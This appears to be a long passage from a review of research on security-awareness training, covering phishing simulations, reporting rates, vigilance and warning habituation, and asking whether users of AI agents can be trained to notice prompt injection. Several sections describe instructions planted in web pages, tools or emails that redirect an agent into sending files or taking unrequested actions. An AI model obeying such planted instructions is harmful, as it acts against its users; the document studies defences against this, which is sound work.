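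Prümmer and colleagues conclude that current training shows a "clear inability" to change behaviour. This is too strong, because the interval for behaviour reaches 0.80, which is also compatible with a large benefit, and overlaps the interval for knowledge (0.58 to 1.46). Some of the behaviour was also self-reported, according to *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, a summary by one of the three researchers on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog. She adds that effects did not differ significantly between games, presentations and discussions, or between online and in-person courses. An earlier meta-analysis of 19 studies with 23,146 participants, described by Koning and Bullee, found a medium effect on average, though some types of training had no effect or a negative one.

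A course on AI agents would probably end with a test in which learners pick the suspicious permission prompt out of a set of ordinary ones. Most would probably do well. Their employer could then be fairly confident that they understood what prompt injection is, but would know much less about whether they would notice it while working.

### Half the gain went within four months

The German office made all of its roughly 2,200 employees attend a three-to-four-hour tutorial on general security, phishing and passwords. Reinheimer and colleagues tested one group of volunteers before the tutorial, another right after it, and others at intervals over the following year. The study had 409 participants, including those who later received reminders.

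The researchers' main measure was d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which accounts for false alarms as well as fakes caught. Counting only the fakes caught would give a perfect score to anyone who called every email a fake. Four participants did that, and the researchers excluded them. The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of fakes a person catches, F is the share of genuine emails they wrongly call fake, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Guessing scores zero. Someone who catches 80 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the genuine emails scores about 1.7.

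| Time of test | People tested | Average d′ | Share of initial gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | – |
| Straight after | 35 | 2.13 | 100% |
| 4 months | 34 | 1.60 | 48% |
| 6 months | 37 | 1.45 | 33% |
| 8 months | 54 | 1.39 | 27% |
| 12 months | 36 | 1.55 | 43% |

About half of the gain was lost by four months and two thirds by six, with little change after that. The small rise at twelve months is probably due to chance, because each row covers different people.

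Reinheimer and colleagues report that the effect wore off after six months, meaning that the six-month group no longer scored significantly higher than people who hadn't yet had the tutorial. That group could still have kept a third of the original gain, since 37 people are too few to reliably detect a difference of that size. The twelve-month group only just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), so some of what people learned may well have lasted a year.

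Other studies report different timing. Baki and Verma describe a study of 353 schoolchildren in which the improvement had disappeared after four weeks, and another in which training had no effect after 10 days but did after 63. Ho and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which the benefit of a single session was gone within a month. But Reinheimer and colleagues list a 2018 paper by Tianjian Zhang among several that still found some effect at the retest, which in Zhang's case was 45 days later. If both accounts describe the same experiment, they conflict, and the experiment can't be used to establish how fast people forget.

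Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, in *Phishing awareness and education* (2022), found much better retention. They gave university students an online version of the German course, in which they had to pass exercises before moving on to the next chapter. The students recognised 63 per cent of fakes before the course, 90 per cent straight afterwards and 85 per cent five months later. But only 16 of the original 46 provided usable data to the end, and they judged the same screenshots each time, which may have helped them.

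Some skills lasted much better than others. Five months after the course, the students caught every email whose link led to an unrelated address. Their success rate with addresses that differed from the real one by a letter or two rose from 46 per cent to 71 per cent, then fell to 42 per cent. They seem to have retained a simple rule but not the skill of reading addresses closely. If training about agents works the same way, users may remember to keep bank statements out of the agent's folder long after they can no longer spot a slightly odd permission prompt.

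Both research groups recommend a refresher after about six months. On the German figures, the gain would shrink to a third by then, so an employer who wanted to keep at least half of it would have to retrain staff about every four months. A yearly course leaves staff with less than half the benefit for most of the year. Reinheimer and colleagues suggest reconsidering standards that set a twelve-month interval, such as the payment card industry's.

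The researchers also tested four kinds of reminder at six months: a text, a video, interactive examples and a much shorter text. Immediately afterwards, every group except the short-text group scored significantly higher than people who hadn't had the tutorial. The researchers retested some members of those three groups another six months later, and their average scores were between about 1.8 and 2.0. The office decided to send all employees the video and the interactive examples every six months.

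That was a reasonable decision, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers compared the reminded employees with people who had never had the tutorial, but the more relevant comparison is with people who had the tutorial and no reminder. A group of 20 such people, also tested at six and twelve months, averaged about 1.4 on the final test. The reminded groups did better, but they had only 12 to 17 members each, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

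All of these intervals come from tests that people knew they were taking. More frequent refreshers would help people retain what they learned but might not prevent many clicks, since recent training made no significant difference to clicking at UC San Diego Health. Courses on agents also have to keep up with product changes. Remembering OpenAI's advice about logged-out mode, for example, doesn't help users now because that setting no longer exists.

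### When easier emails look like learning

Companies that train everyone have no control group, so they compare their staff's results with those from some months earlier. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more impressive recent results from such a comparison. During 2024, a European holding company sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to over 1,300 employees in 20 subsidiaries. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. Tóth and colleagues wanted to see whether compulsory lessons would work, since the voluntary ones in the first ETH Zurich trial had not.

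The failure rate, which here also counted opening attachments and submitting information, was 8.5 per cent in January. It fell to 2.8 per cent in August and averaged 4.2 per cent over the last three months of the year, about half the January rate. Tóth and colleagues attribute the drop to training. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021) also reports a steady improvement over about a year, and Ho and colleagues mention two earlier workplace studies in which failure rates fell, though neither had a true control group.

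Part of the summer drop was due to holidays rather than learning. The company requires staff to take holidays in July and August, and many of the emails sent then went unread or were read only after people came back. The holidays don't explain why the rate was still low in the autumn, but the choice of emails might. The company used 31 different emails, and their success rates ranged from zero to 36 per cent.

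Changing how many people receive each of two of those emails is enough to reproduce the whole improvement. One asked employees to update their personal information for the human resources department and fooled 10.8 per cent of recipients. Another told them they had two new messages in Microsoft Teams and fooled 2.6 per cent. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who learn nothing during the year, so these rates stay the same. In January it sends the personal information email to 720 people and the Teams email to the other 280. About 78 people fall for the first and 7 for the second, a failure rate of 8.5 per cent. In December it sends the personal information email to 200 people and the Teams email to 800. About 22 people fall for the first and 21 for the second, so the failure rate drops to roughly 4.2 per cent and the company appears to have halved its risk.

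Nothing suggests that the holding company chose easier emails on purpose, and its training may have helped. Tóth and colleagues point out that emails of every emotional and contextual type became less effective at a similar pace, which would be odd if the mix had shifted from one type to another. But the types are broad, so emails of the same type can differ in how many people they fool. The personal information email and one titled "Can you assist me with this?" both used the employee's name, appeared to come from inside the company, and played on curiosity and helpfulness, yet the second fooled only 0.8 per cent. Sending the same mix of emails every month to different random groups would have separated the effect of training from changes in the emails.

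Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70 per cent of employees who fell for one email never fell for another, and they credit the immediate feedback. This is not strong evidence of learning, because the figure could be at least as high without any. The overall failure rate was 5.1 per cent, and each employee received about ten emails. If everyone had a 5.1 per cent chance of falling for each email and learned nothing, 41 per cent would fall for at least one, and 78 per cent of those would fall for exactly one.

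In the months when they joined, new employees made up less than 10 per cent of the workforce but about 25 per cent of the failures, so they failed at roughly three times the rate of their colleagues. Yet every new employee had to complete an online course and answer at least eight out of ten questions correctly before getting access to the company's systems, so they had passed the test more recently than many of their colleagues. Perhaps they didn't yet know what a normal email from their own human resources department looked like. New users of an agent may have the same trouble, because they haven't yet seen how it usually carries out a task.

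A study by Siadati and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues summarise, dealt better with the problem of easier emails. It used eight months of records from an organisation with 19,000 employees, each of whom received a random selection from 26 lures, so it is unlikely that the trained employees simply got easier ones. Siadati and colleagues concluded that training seemed to help people recognise persuasive attacks. But they also lacked a randomised control group, so they had to use a statistical model to estimate how employees would have behaved without training. Their result deserves more weight than a simple before-and-after figure, but less than a randomised trial.

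Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. But organisations that take training seriously probably also install better filters and update their software sooner, and either could explain the difference.

### What happens after a click and a lesson

Hydari and colleagues used far more data than most of these studies used, and their paper shows that the usual methods can be badly misleading. Their university records cover 192,840 simulated emails sent to employees, about ten per person.

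Only employees who clicked on an email saw a lesson, so simply comparing those who saw one with those who didn't makes training look harmful. After adjusting for which email came next, employees who had clicked on one email were 11.6 percentage points more likely than others to click on the next, mostly because some people are consistently more likely to click.

The obvious remedy, comparing each employee with their own record, can make training look helpful even when it has no effect. A click on one email appeared to lower the chance of clicking on the next by 8.8 percentage points, but Hydari and colleagues reject that result as a statistical artefact known as Nickell bias, which arises when each person's record is short. If someone clicks on two of ten emails at random, each clicked email leaves one click among the other nine (11 per cent), while each ignored email leaves two (22 per cent).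 Clicking seems to halve the risk of another click although the person hasn't changed, so a company could in good faith publish such a result as proof that its training works.

Hydari and colleagues made two adjustments to address both problems. The first accounts for lasting differences between people, using information such as their department, their job status and whether they clicked on the first email they received. On its own, this reduced the estimate from 11.6 points to 1.4. The second gives less weight to clicks that were likely given an employee's past behaviour and more to clicks that were unlikely. With both adjustments, the estimate was 7.1 points.

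Hydari and colleagues expect the true effect to lie between those two estimates. The higher estimate comes from a simpler type of model, because standard software couldn't combine the weights with a separate baseline for each employee. It may therefore partly reflect lasting differences between employees, which is a reason to suspect that the true effect is well below 7.1.

Even the lower estimate does not show that the lesson did harm, because it measures the combined effect of clicking and seeing a lesson, compared with not clicking. The university had no group of employees who clicked and saw no lesson, as the randomised trials did, so its records can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking. The campaigns were also nearly three months apart on average, long enough for people to forget much of a short lesson. The estimates are still evidence against the idea that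 falling for a simulated email and reading the explanation leaves people safer than they were before.

The increase was much larger when the next email used similar tactics. Hydari and colleagues recorded whether each email used authority, urgency, money, curiosity or a connection to the university, then measured how much the tactics in consecutive emails overlapped. A click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 4.1 points if the two had no tactics in common, and by 11.1 points if they used exactly the same ones. If the lessons had taught people to recognise a tactic, they should have done best on emails that repeated it. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a familiar tactic triggers the same quick reaction as before. It's also possible that some people are always vulnerable to urgency and others to money, and the study's adjustments might not fully capture such lasting differences.

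The design of the lesson also mattered. When the page had none of the features that the researchers recorded, a click raised the chance of another click by 6.2 percentage points. The increase was only 1.3 points when the page explained the emotion or mental shortcut that the email had exploited, and 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero, when it also explicitly asked readers to report suspicious emails.

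These results are promising but uncertain, partly because the university used the emotional explanations only after emails that appealed to curiosity, and employees who fell for those emails were less likely to click again anyway. After Hydari and colleagues adjusted for this, the explanations were still associated with less repeat clicking, but 17 campaigns are too few to rule out other differences between the emails. Even the best pages only removed the increase in later clicking that followed a first click.

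Hydari and colleagues suspect that harmless tests can make people bolder. An employee who clicks, sees a friendly page and suffers no consequences may conclude that clicking is fairly safe. The researchers cite the finding that a click raised the chance of the next one by 8.0 points among people who spent at least 20 seconds on the page, compared with 6.9 among those who left within ten seconds or let it time out. This is only weak support, because the difference is small and employees chose how long to stay.

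The same thing could happen if an agent company tested its users with staged injections. A user who approves a harmful action and then sees a polite explanation also learns that approving it did no damage. The university's records suggest that the explanation should cover why the request seemed reasonable and exactly how to report the next one, but a company would need to test this against a control group before relying on it.

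## Whether employees report attacks

Ignoring a phishing email protects only the employee who ignores it, but reporting it can protect everyone else who received it, because the security team can then block the link and delete the remaining copies. A company needs far fewer people to report an attack than to avoid clicking, since one early report may be enough to stop the rest of the campaign, while a single click may let an attacker in.

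Suppose each recipient of an email independently has the same chance p of reporting it. The chance that none of n recipients reports it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 recipients and a p of 5 per cent, that chance is less than one in a billion billion, even though about 950 of them don't report it. If the email goes to one person, the chance of no report is 95 per cent.

| Recipients | No report if 10% report | No report if 5% report | No report if 0.5% report |
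|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.7% |

Training that doubled the reporting rate from 5 to 10 per cent would hardly change the chance that someone reports a mass mailing, although the first report would probably come sooner. It would raise that chance more for an email sent to ten people, and very little for an email sent to one.

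In practice, recipients' decisions to report aren't fully independent. They all get the same email, so a convincing one lowers everyone's chance of reporting it, and some people may assume that a colleague has already dealt with it. A report also helps only if somebody acts on it.

### Fifteen months of reports at one company

The first ETH Zurich trial tested whether a large workforce could collectively detect phishing. The company gave the 14,733 participants and about 6,300 other employees a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages. A commercial filter then examined each reported email more slowly and strictly than the ordinary filter could, for instance by following its links. IT staff could confirm or overrule the result.

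About 29 per cent of the participants reported at least one simulated phishing email. In total, they reported 11,035 of the 117,864 emails, or roughly 9 per cent. Office staff who used computers all day reported 22 per cent of the emails they received, compared with 7.6 per cent for employees, such as shop workers, who mostly used a single program.

About 10 per cent of reports arrived within five minutes of the email's delivery, 20 per cent within fifteen minutes, and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and that one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. The chance of that is about 93 per cent with 25 reports, but only 57 per cent with eight. A report within half an hour is very likely in either case.

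These are estimates because the company sent its simulated emails to individuals at random times, never to thousands of people at once. Half an hour may also be too late for some recipients. *Phishing Reporting in Organizations*, by Burda, Allodi and colleagues, cites earlier research in which a significant share of victims fell for an attack within its first few hours.

Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of the reports at 68 per cent, or 79 per cent if reporting spam counts as correct. The 68 per cent appears to include the simulated emails, which made up most of the reports. Of the 7,191 other emails that employees reported, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, leaving about 1,300 (18 per cent) that were malicious. The true number could be somewhat higher, since an attack that the filter missed would have counted as a false alarm unless IT staff overruled the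 filter.

All these false alarms made little work for the security team, because the filter handled more than 90 per cent of the reports from outside the exercise. Its staff decided 689 cases themselves, about 1.5 a day for a workforce of 21,000, and overruled the filter in 50 of them. A company without such a filter would have had to read every report.

Employees also kept reporting at a steady rate for all 15 months. This took little work from most of them, since nine in ten of those who reported any emails reported six or fewer.

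In the last five months of the study, the company received 918 reports of real phishing emails. It searched for similar messages and found 252 large campaigns that had sent its staff 28,830 emails. This is the study's best evidence that a few reports can expose an attack on many people. Lain and colleagues conclude that the reports would have revealed the campaigns soon after they began, but they didn't measure how many clicks a faster response would have prevented.

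### How common reporting is now

In Fortra's *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* (2026), 10.5 per cent of 14 million recipients reported the simulated phishing emails they were sent. Fortra sells security training and takes the figure as proof that people need more training. But the figure is close to the rate at the ETH Zurich partner company, and higher than the 5.6 per cent in the university records that Hydari and colleagues analysed.

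Reporting rates varied widely by industry and company size. Bank employees reported 31 per cent of the emails and insurance employees 0.4 per cent. The rate was about 10 per cent at companies with at least 10,000 employees and 2.5 per cent at those with fewer than 250. If a small company receives 50 copies of an email and each recipient has a 2.5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 28 per cent chance that nobody will. Small companies are therefore more likely to get no reports at all, because fewer employees receive the email and each is less likely to report it.

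Some of Fortra's figures probably reflect missing records. The rate is 0.00 per cent for both the Middle East and the gaming industry. These customers probably had no reporting button or didn't log its use, since it is unlikely that nobody ever noticed a fake. If so, the true average is higher than 10.5 per cent.

Verizon, an American telecoms company that also sells security services, found a higher reporting rate in results its partners contributed from exercises in 2023. According to IT Brew (2024), more than 20 per cent of users reported the simulated email, and just over 10 per cent of those who had clicked on it did so.

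The highest reporting rates come from Hoxhunt, which sells a training programme built around reporting. *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) uses data from 4 million Hoxhunt users and puts the reporting rate at about 10 per cent under conventional quarterly training and 67 per cent after a year of Hoxhunt's programme. In the same data, the fastest 5 per cent of users report a threat within 39 seconds. These users matter most in a large mailing, because the security team needs only one report to start work.

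Baker and Cartier's study has no control group. Its users also have good reason to expect each simulated email, because Hoxhunt sends one every ten days and rewards people for reporting it. The 67 per cent rate shows that most people will take part in such a programme, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do about a real attack, which carries no promise of a reward.

In Baker and Cartier's data on real threats, the share of users who had reported at least one rose from 13 per cent at the start of training to 64 per cent after a year. But this share is a running total, which goes up even if nobody improves. If 7 per cent of the users who had not yet reported a real threat did so each month, with no change in anyone's skill, the total would also reach 64 per cent after a year.

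### What makes people report

None of these studies randomly gave a report button to some employees and withheld it from others, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else a company does. A button does have the practical advantage of attaching the suspicious email to the report automatically. *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) covers 50,000 emails reported at a bank with about 60,000 employees, who could press a button or forward the email by hand. The bank's reviewers couldn't classify 2.5 per cent of these emails, mainly because people had sent them in incorrectly, for example without the text of the suspicious message.

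The evidence that feedback increases reporting is weaker than it first appears. In the ETH Zurich trial, the company randomly chose half the participants to get feedback on every report, while the rest got it only when they had reported a legitimate email. Lain and colleagues found that people who received confirmation of a correct report later reported more. But they left out everyone who never reported anything, and they moved people assigned to get confirmation who reported only legitimate emails into the comparison group. Most employees who reported only legitimate emails had reported just one, so moving them lowered the comparison group's average. Feedback may still help, but the comparison was no longer fully random and favoured that conclusion.

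Rewards have had mixed results. In the second ETH Zurich trial by Lain and colleagues, the company promised some employees a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email. They reported no more than employees without the offer, and only a few of those interviewed afterwards knew about it. One who did said the chocolate was "not a motivation to do more". The trial shows that announcing a small prize in one email doesn't increase reporting, perhaps because most people forget the email.

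Stronger incentives did better in three experiments in a simulated workplace, reported by Jensen, Wright and colleagues (2022) in *Improving Phishing Reporting Using Security Gamification*. Publicly crediting people for their reports, with rewards for correct ones and punishments for mistakes, gave the best balance between accuracy and the number of people reporting. The researchers warn that displaying the incentives publicly may increase false alarms. Employees might also react differently to a public scoreboard that stayed up for years.

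Many people who report phishing don't seem to need a prize. Burda and colleagues interviewed 49 employees who had reported phishing at a European university that ran no official awareness training. Their main motive was to protect the organisation and their colleagues, and some reported emails "just in case". They were also more inclined to report convincing fakes than crude ones, because they thought others would fall for the convincing ones. Convincing fakes may still go unreported more often, since people have to recognise a fake before they can report it. The study included only people who report, so it can't show how they differ from people who don't.

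The effect of training on reporting is uncertain. Baker and Cartier quote Verizon's 2025 report, in which users with more recent training reported 21 per cent of phishing emails, against a base rate of 5 per cent. This is a correlation, and companies that train their staff often probably also send more reminders and make reporting easier. In the fintech trial, which assigned training at random, training made no significant difference to reporting.

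Training may also make people report more emails without making them more accurate. At the bank, 35 per cent of reported emails were harmless and 26 per cent were malicious, with simulations making up much of the rest. Reports of harmless emails rose around the yearly online course, and again during and after a large wave of simulated phishing. Reports of malicious emails didn't rise after the simulations. Nobody controlled how many real attacks arrived in those weeks, so the cause can't be established from the bank's records, but the pattern would fit training that made people warier without making them better at recognising attacks.

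Some of these false alarms were reasonable. One genuine email gave staff 60 minutes to change an expired password, and so many reported it that reports visibly peaked in December. The sender was at fault, and employees who had learned to distrust urgent requests were applying the lesson correctly. Time pressure appeared in 80 per cent of the harmless emails that people reported and 72 per cent of the malicious ones.

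Security specialists often warn that blaming people for failing simulations discourages them from reporting attacks. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, surveyed people who run awareness programmes and found that over 90 per cent of their organisations used sanctions. It then ran an experiment in which some participants lost part of their pay if they fell for a phishing email. The punishment made them less likely to be fooled, but it also made them more anxious, and they found it less fair and the work more mentally demanding. A brief training message reduced mistakes without these drawbacks.

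The experiment measured detection and well-being but did not measure reporting. CREST itself notes that some of the claims about blame, including that it reduces reporting in the long term, had not been directly tested. A company that wants its employees to admit mistakes has good reason not to punish them, but it can't say how many more reports this will bring.

### Reporting a manipulated agent

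The advantage of numbers also applies to AI agents when one attack reaches many users. If an attacker plants instructions in a popular web page or a widely used tool, thousands of agents may read them, and a report from one user could help the agent's maker protect the others. If the attacker instead emails the instructions to one person whose agent reads their inbox, as in the first row of the table, the attack will probably go unreported.

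Even in a large attack, each affected user is less likely to make a report than someone who receives a phishing email, because they may never see the text that redirected their agent. If each user had a one in a thousand chance of reporting the attack, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none of 1,000 affected users would report it.

Users may also mistake an attack for an ordinary error. Someone whose agent sent a file to the wrong address might apologise to the recipient, correct the instructions and carry on. People taught to report only suspected attacks wouldn't report such cases. It would be more useful to ask them to report any message, purchase or file transfer that they didn't request and can't explain, even if it looks like a mistake.

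This would produce many false alarms. At the ETH Zurich partner company, only about 18 per cent of reports from outside the exercise concerned malicious emails, and the share would probably be lower for agents, which make mistakes of their own and rarely come under attack. The company coped because software did most of the sorting. The equivalent for agents would be software that searches everything the agent read before the unwanted action for planted instructions, which would require the report to include the agent's activity log. A report that the agent sent the wrong file, without the log, would be as hard to investigate as the bank's reports without the suspicious email attached.

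Anthropic asks users on its main safety page to report suspicious behaviour. The other company's main safety page has no such request, and neither page gives figures that can be compared with those for phishing. Employers can also let staff report agent incidents to the security team in the same way as phishing. The team could then check whether colleagues' agents had opened the same document.

People who have already approved a harmful action will be the hardest to get reports from. In the first ETH Zurich trial, only 6 per cent of employees who fell for a simulated email and saw no training page reported it immediately. The others may not have realised what had happened, or may not have wanted to admit it. A user who has approved an agent's request faces the same two obstacles, and Anthropic's rule that users are responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf may make them more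 reluctant to come forward. The motive for reporting that Burda and colleagues heard most often was protecting colleagues. Someone using an agent alone has no colleagues to protect, and their report would benefit other customers they will never meet.

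## Experiments on rare signals, long watches and repeated warnings

Someone who uses an agent every day may approve thousands of harmless actions before the first attack, if one ever comes. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, when radar operators spent hours watching for submarines that seldom appeared. Few of their experiments tested a training course, but they show how well people stay alert for rare events and what helps them do it.

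### Rare targets are easier to miss

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for particular objects, a simplified version of screening luggage. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect. The rare targets were no harder to see, but people had learned not to expect them.

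*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this expectation could cause misses. People may stop searching a picture sooner when it seems empty, demand more evidence before they call something a target, or pay less attention to objects that resemble one. A user reviewing permission prompts might similarly read less of each one and refuse only if something looks obviously wrong.

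Other researchers have found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and people watching for road hazards. Radiologists and screeners have far more training than any agent user will get, so expertise evidently doesn't remove it.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the effect with email. Participants handled 300 messages in a simulated clerical job, and attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the messages. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. Each person in that group received only three attacks, so the experiment can compare the groups but can't show how good any individual was at detecting attacks.

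Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox". The more attacks the filters stop, the worse people become at catching the rest. Better filters are still worth having. If a filter cuts the attacks reaching a user from 100 to 10, and the user's miss rate rises from 7 to 30 per cent, as in the picture searches, the number that succeed still falls from seven to three. But a company can't assume that users will catch the same share of attacks as they did when attacks were common.

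Real attacks on agents are probably much rarer than one in a hundred. An experiment with one attack per 10,000 items would be hard to run, because each participant would have to judge tens of thousands of items to see a few attacks.

### Practice targets help, within limits

Most attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including a delay before people could answer and an eye tracker that showed them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Filming people improved their performance overall but didn't shrink the gap between rare and common targets. Results are mixed on whether adding a second searcher helps.

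One change of instructions did eliminate the effect. When researchers asked people to pick the object most like the target, instead of saying whether a target was present, they often picked the actual target. But with this method, people pick an object in every picture, even when there is no target. When other researchers then also asked whether the chosen object really was a target, the effect returned.

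Motivation seems to help somewhat. The 2025 paper on intrinsic motivation reports a smaller prevalence effect when people were more motivated and when they received false feedback. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, but rarity still influenced people more than reward did.

The most practical remedy so far is to show people more targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. The bursts also increased false alarms.

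Becker and colleagues tested a similar method on 102 students, who looked for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary condition, 10 per cent of 250 displays contained a T. The researchers also tested adding 50 displays with feedback, either as a block in the middle or scattered throughout. The scattered displays all contained a T, which raised the share of displays with a T from 10 to 25 per cent. Both versions helped students find more of the original Ts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent in every condition.

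When students in further experiments had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the added displays contained it. Eye tracking showed that students looked more readily at shapes resembling the one they had practised on, but did not inspect more of the display. The last experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, rather than from the feedback alone. This fits the second ETH Zurich trial, in which the reminder seemed to matter more than the lesson.

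Airports already use something like this method. Their Threat Image Projection system inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and screeners get immediate feedback when they spot one. Airports have used it mainly to train and monitor staff, but the extra images may also directly improve detection of real weapons.

Staged injections might do the same for agent users. If they all involved sending a file to an unfamiliar address, then, judging by the letter experiments, users would get better at noticing such addresses but perhaps not at noticing an agent that deletes the wrong folder. A useful programme would therefore need many kinds of staged attack, and new ones as attackers changed their methods.

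The results of such a programme would probably overstate how well people do without it. If one prompt in a hundred is a staged attack and users catch 80 per cent of them, that rate applies to people who meet attacks regularly. It may fall once the simulations stop, and users may also have learned to recognise the company's style of fake. This caution applies even more strongly to the phishing tests in which half the emails were fake.

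### Long watches and reliable machines

In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved one small step per second around a blank dial. About twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second. The miss rate then rose only slightly over the rest of the two-hour watch.

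The task took almost no skill, so explaining better what to look for could hardly have prevented this decline in vigilance. Watchers kept up their performance when Mackworth told them after each signal whether they had caught it, or when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Agent users can take breaks, but they rarely get such feedback, because when they miss an attack, the task can look exactly as if it had finished normally.

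Wandering attention may also explain much of the prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people from the general population as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, teaching people the signs of an attack does little to help them when their attention has wandered.

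Mackworth's results apply most directly to watching an agent work, and less directly to answering a permission prompt, which stays open until the user responds. But people can tire of prompts too. According to the website Hyrax, testers supervising a coding agent caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

An agent usually gets things right, which also gives its user a reason to relax that Mackworth's watchers didn't have. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this in 1993 with a simulated flight task. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who had only the engines to monitor caught nearly all of the failures.

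This tendency to under-check a machine that usually works is called automation complacency. It is partly a sensible way to divide attention, since someone with three jobs should spend the least time on the one that seems to be going well. Agent users are in much the same position as the participants with three jobs, because they usually have other work to do. As agents make fewer ordinary mistakes, users will also have fewer reminders that checking is worthwhile.

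In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Training that includes automation failures is more promising. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey, 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though not thoroughly enough to remove the risk.

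That is some of the best evidence in this area for training that lets users watch a realistic agent get hijacked in a safe exercise, which may work better than telling them it could happen. But the experiment was small, and it tested people soon after training on a task they knew included faults. It doesn't show how long the extra checking would last if the agent then worked properly for months.

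### Warnings that people stop seeing

A user can look straight at a prompt and still barely take it in. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings repeatedly. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply on the second viewing and fell further with each repetition. Psychologists call this habituation. It happens with many kinds of repeated sights and sounds, so it isn't a sign of carelessness.

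To test whether the effect lasted beyond a single session in a scanner, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) followed people over a five-day working week in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* and found the same pattern. Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018) quotes their finding that attention partly recovered from one day to the next, but not enough to offset the decline over the week.

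As a remedy, they tested a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time. It held people's attention significantly better than a fixed design, and four variations were enough. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) then tried it for three weeks on the permission warnings shown when people installed apps. By the end, nearly 80 per cent of people who saw the changing warnings still behaved securely, compared with 55 per cent of those who saw fixed ones.

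These experiments compared designs and did not test training, so they can't show whether a course would slow habituation. They do suggest that the company that writes a prompt has more control over habituation than the person who reads the prompt. Changing a prompt's appearance may get people to look at every request again, but it doesn't help them identify which of a hundred similar requests came from an attacker.

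Some warnings work well even at large scale. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt used Firefox and Chrome data to study how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Users ignored only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing sites, and a quarter of Chrome's. They ignored a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify a site's identity or the security of the connection, and 70 per cent of Chrome's. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer people visually towards the safe choice, which raised the share who heeded it by nearly 30 percentage points.

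Akhawe and Felt rightly reject the idea that people ignore all security messages, and none of these users had to take a course first. But a malware warning differs from a typical permission prompt. It is rare, it appears because software has already found something wrong, and the safe choice is easy, since there is usually another website. A permission prompt often appears because the agent has reached an ordinary step, and refusing it stops the user's work. As CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports, Akhawe and Felt also recommend limiting the number of warnings, which an agent that asks about everything fails to do.

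### How many refusals stop a real attack

Even a reviewer who never got tired or bored would have trouble with rare attacks, because most of their alarms would be false. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the share of refused prompts that are real attacks:

share of refusals that are attacks = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

Here b is the base rate of attacks, H is the share of attacks the reviewer catches, and F is the share of harmless prompts they refuse. The fraction is correct refusals divided by all refusals.

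Suppose 100 of a million permission prompts are attacks, so b is 0.0001. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of attacks stops 80 and lets 20 through. If the same reviewer wrongly refuses 3 per cent of the 999,900 harmless prompts, they also block 29,997 legitimate actions. Only 80 of the 30,077 refusals, or about one in 376, are correct.

This is a very good reviewer, who would score about 2.7 on the d′ scale used in the German study. The office staff averaged 2.1 straight after their tutorial. Someone with the staff's average score who also refused 3 per cent of harmless prompts would catch only about 60 of the 100 attacks.

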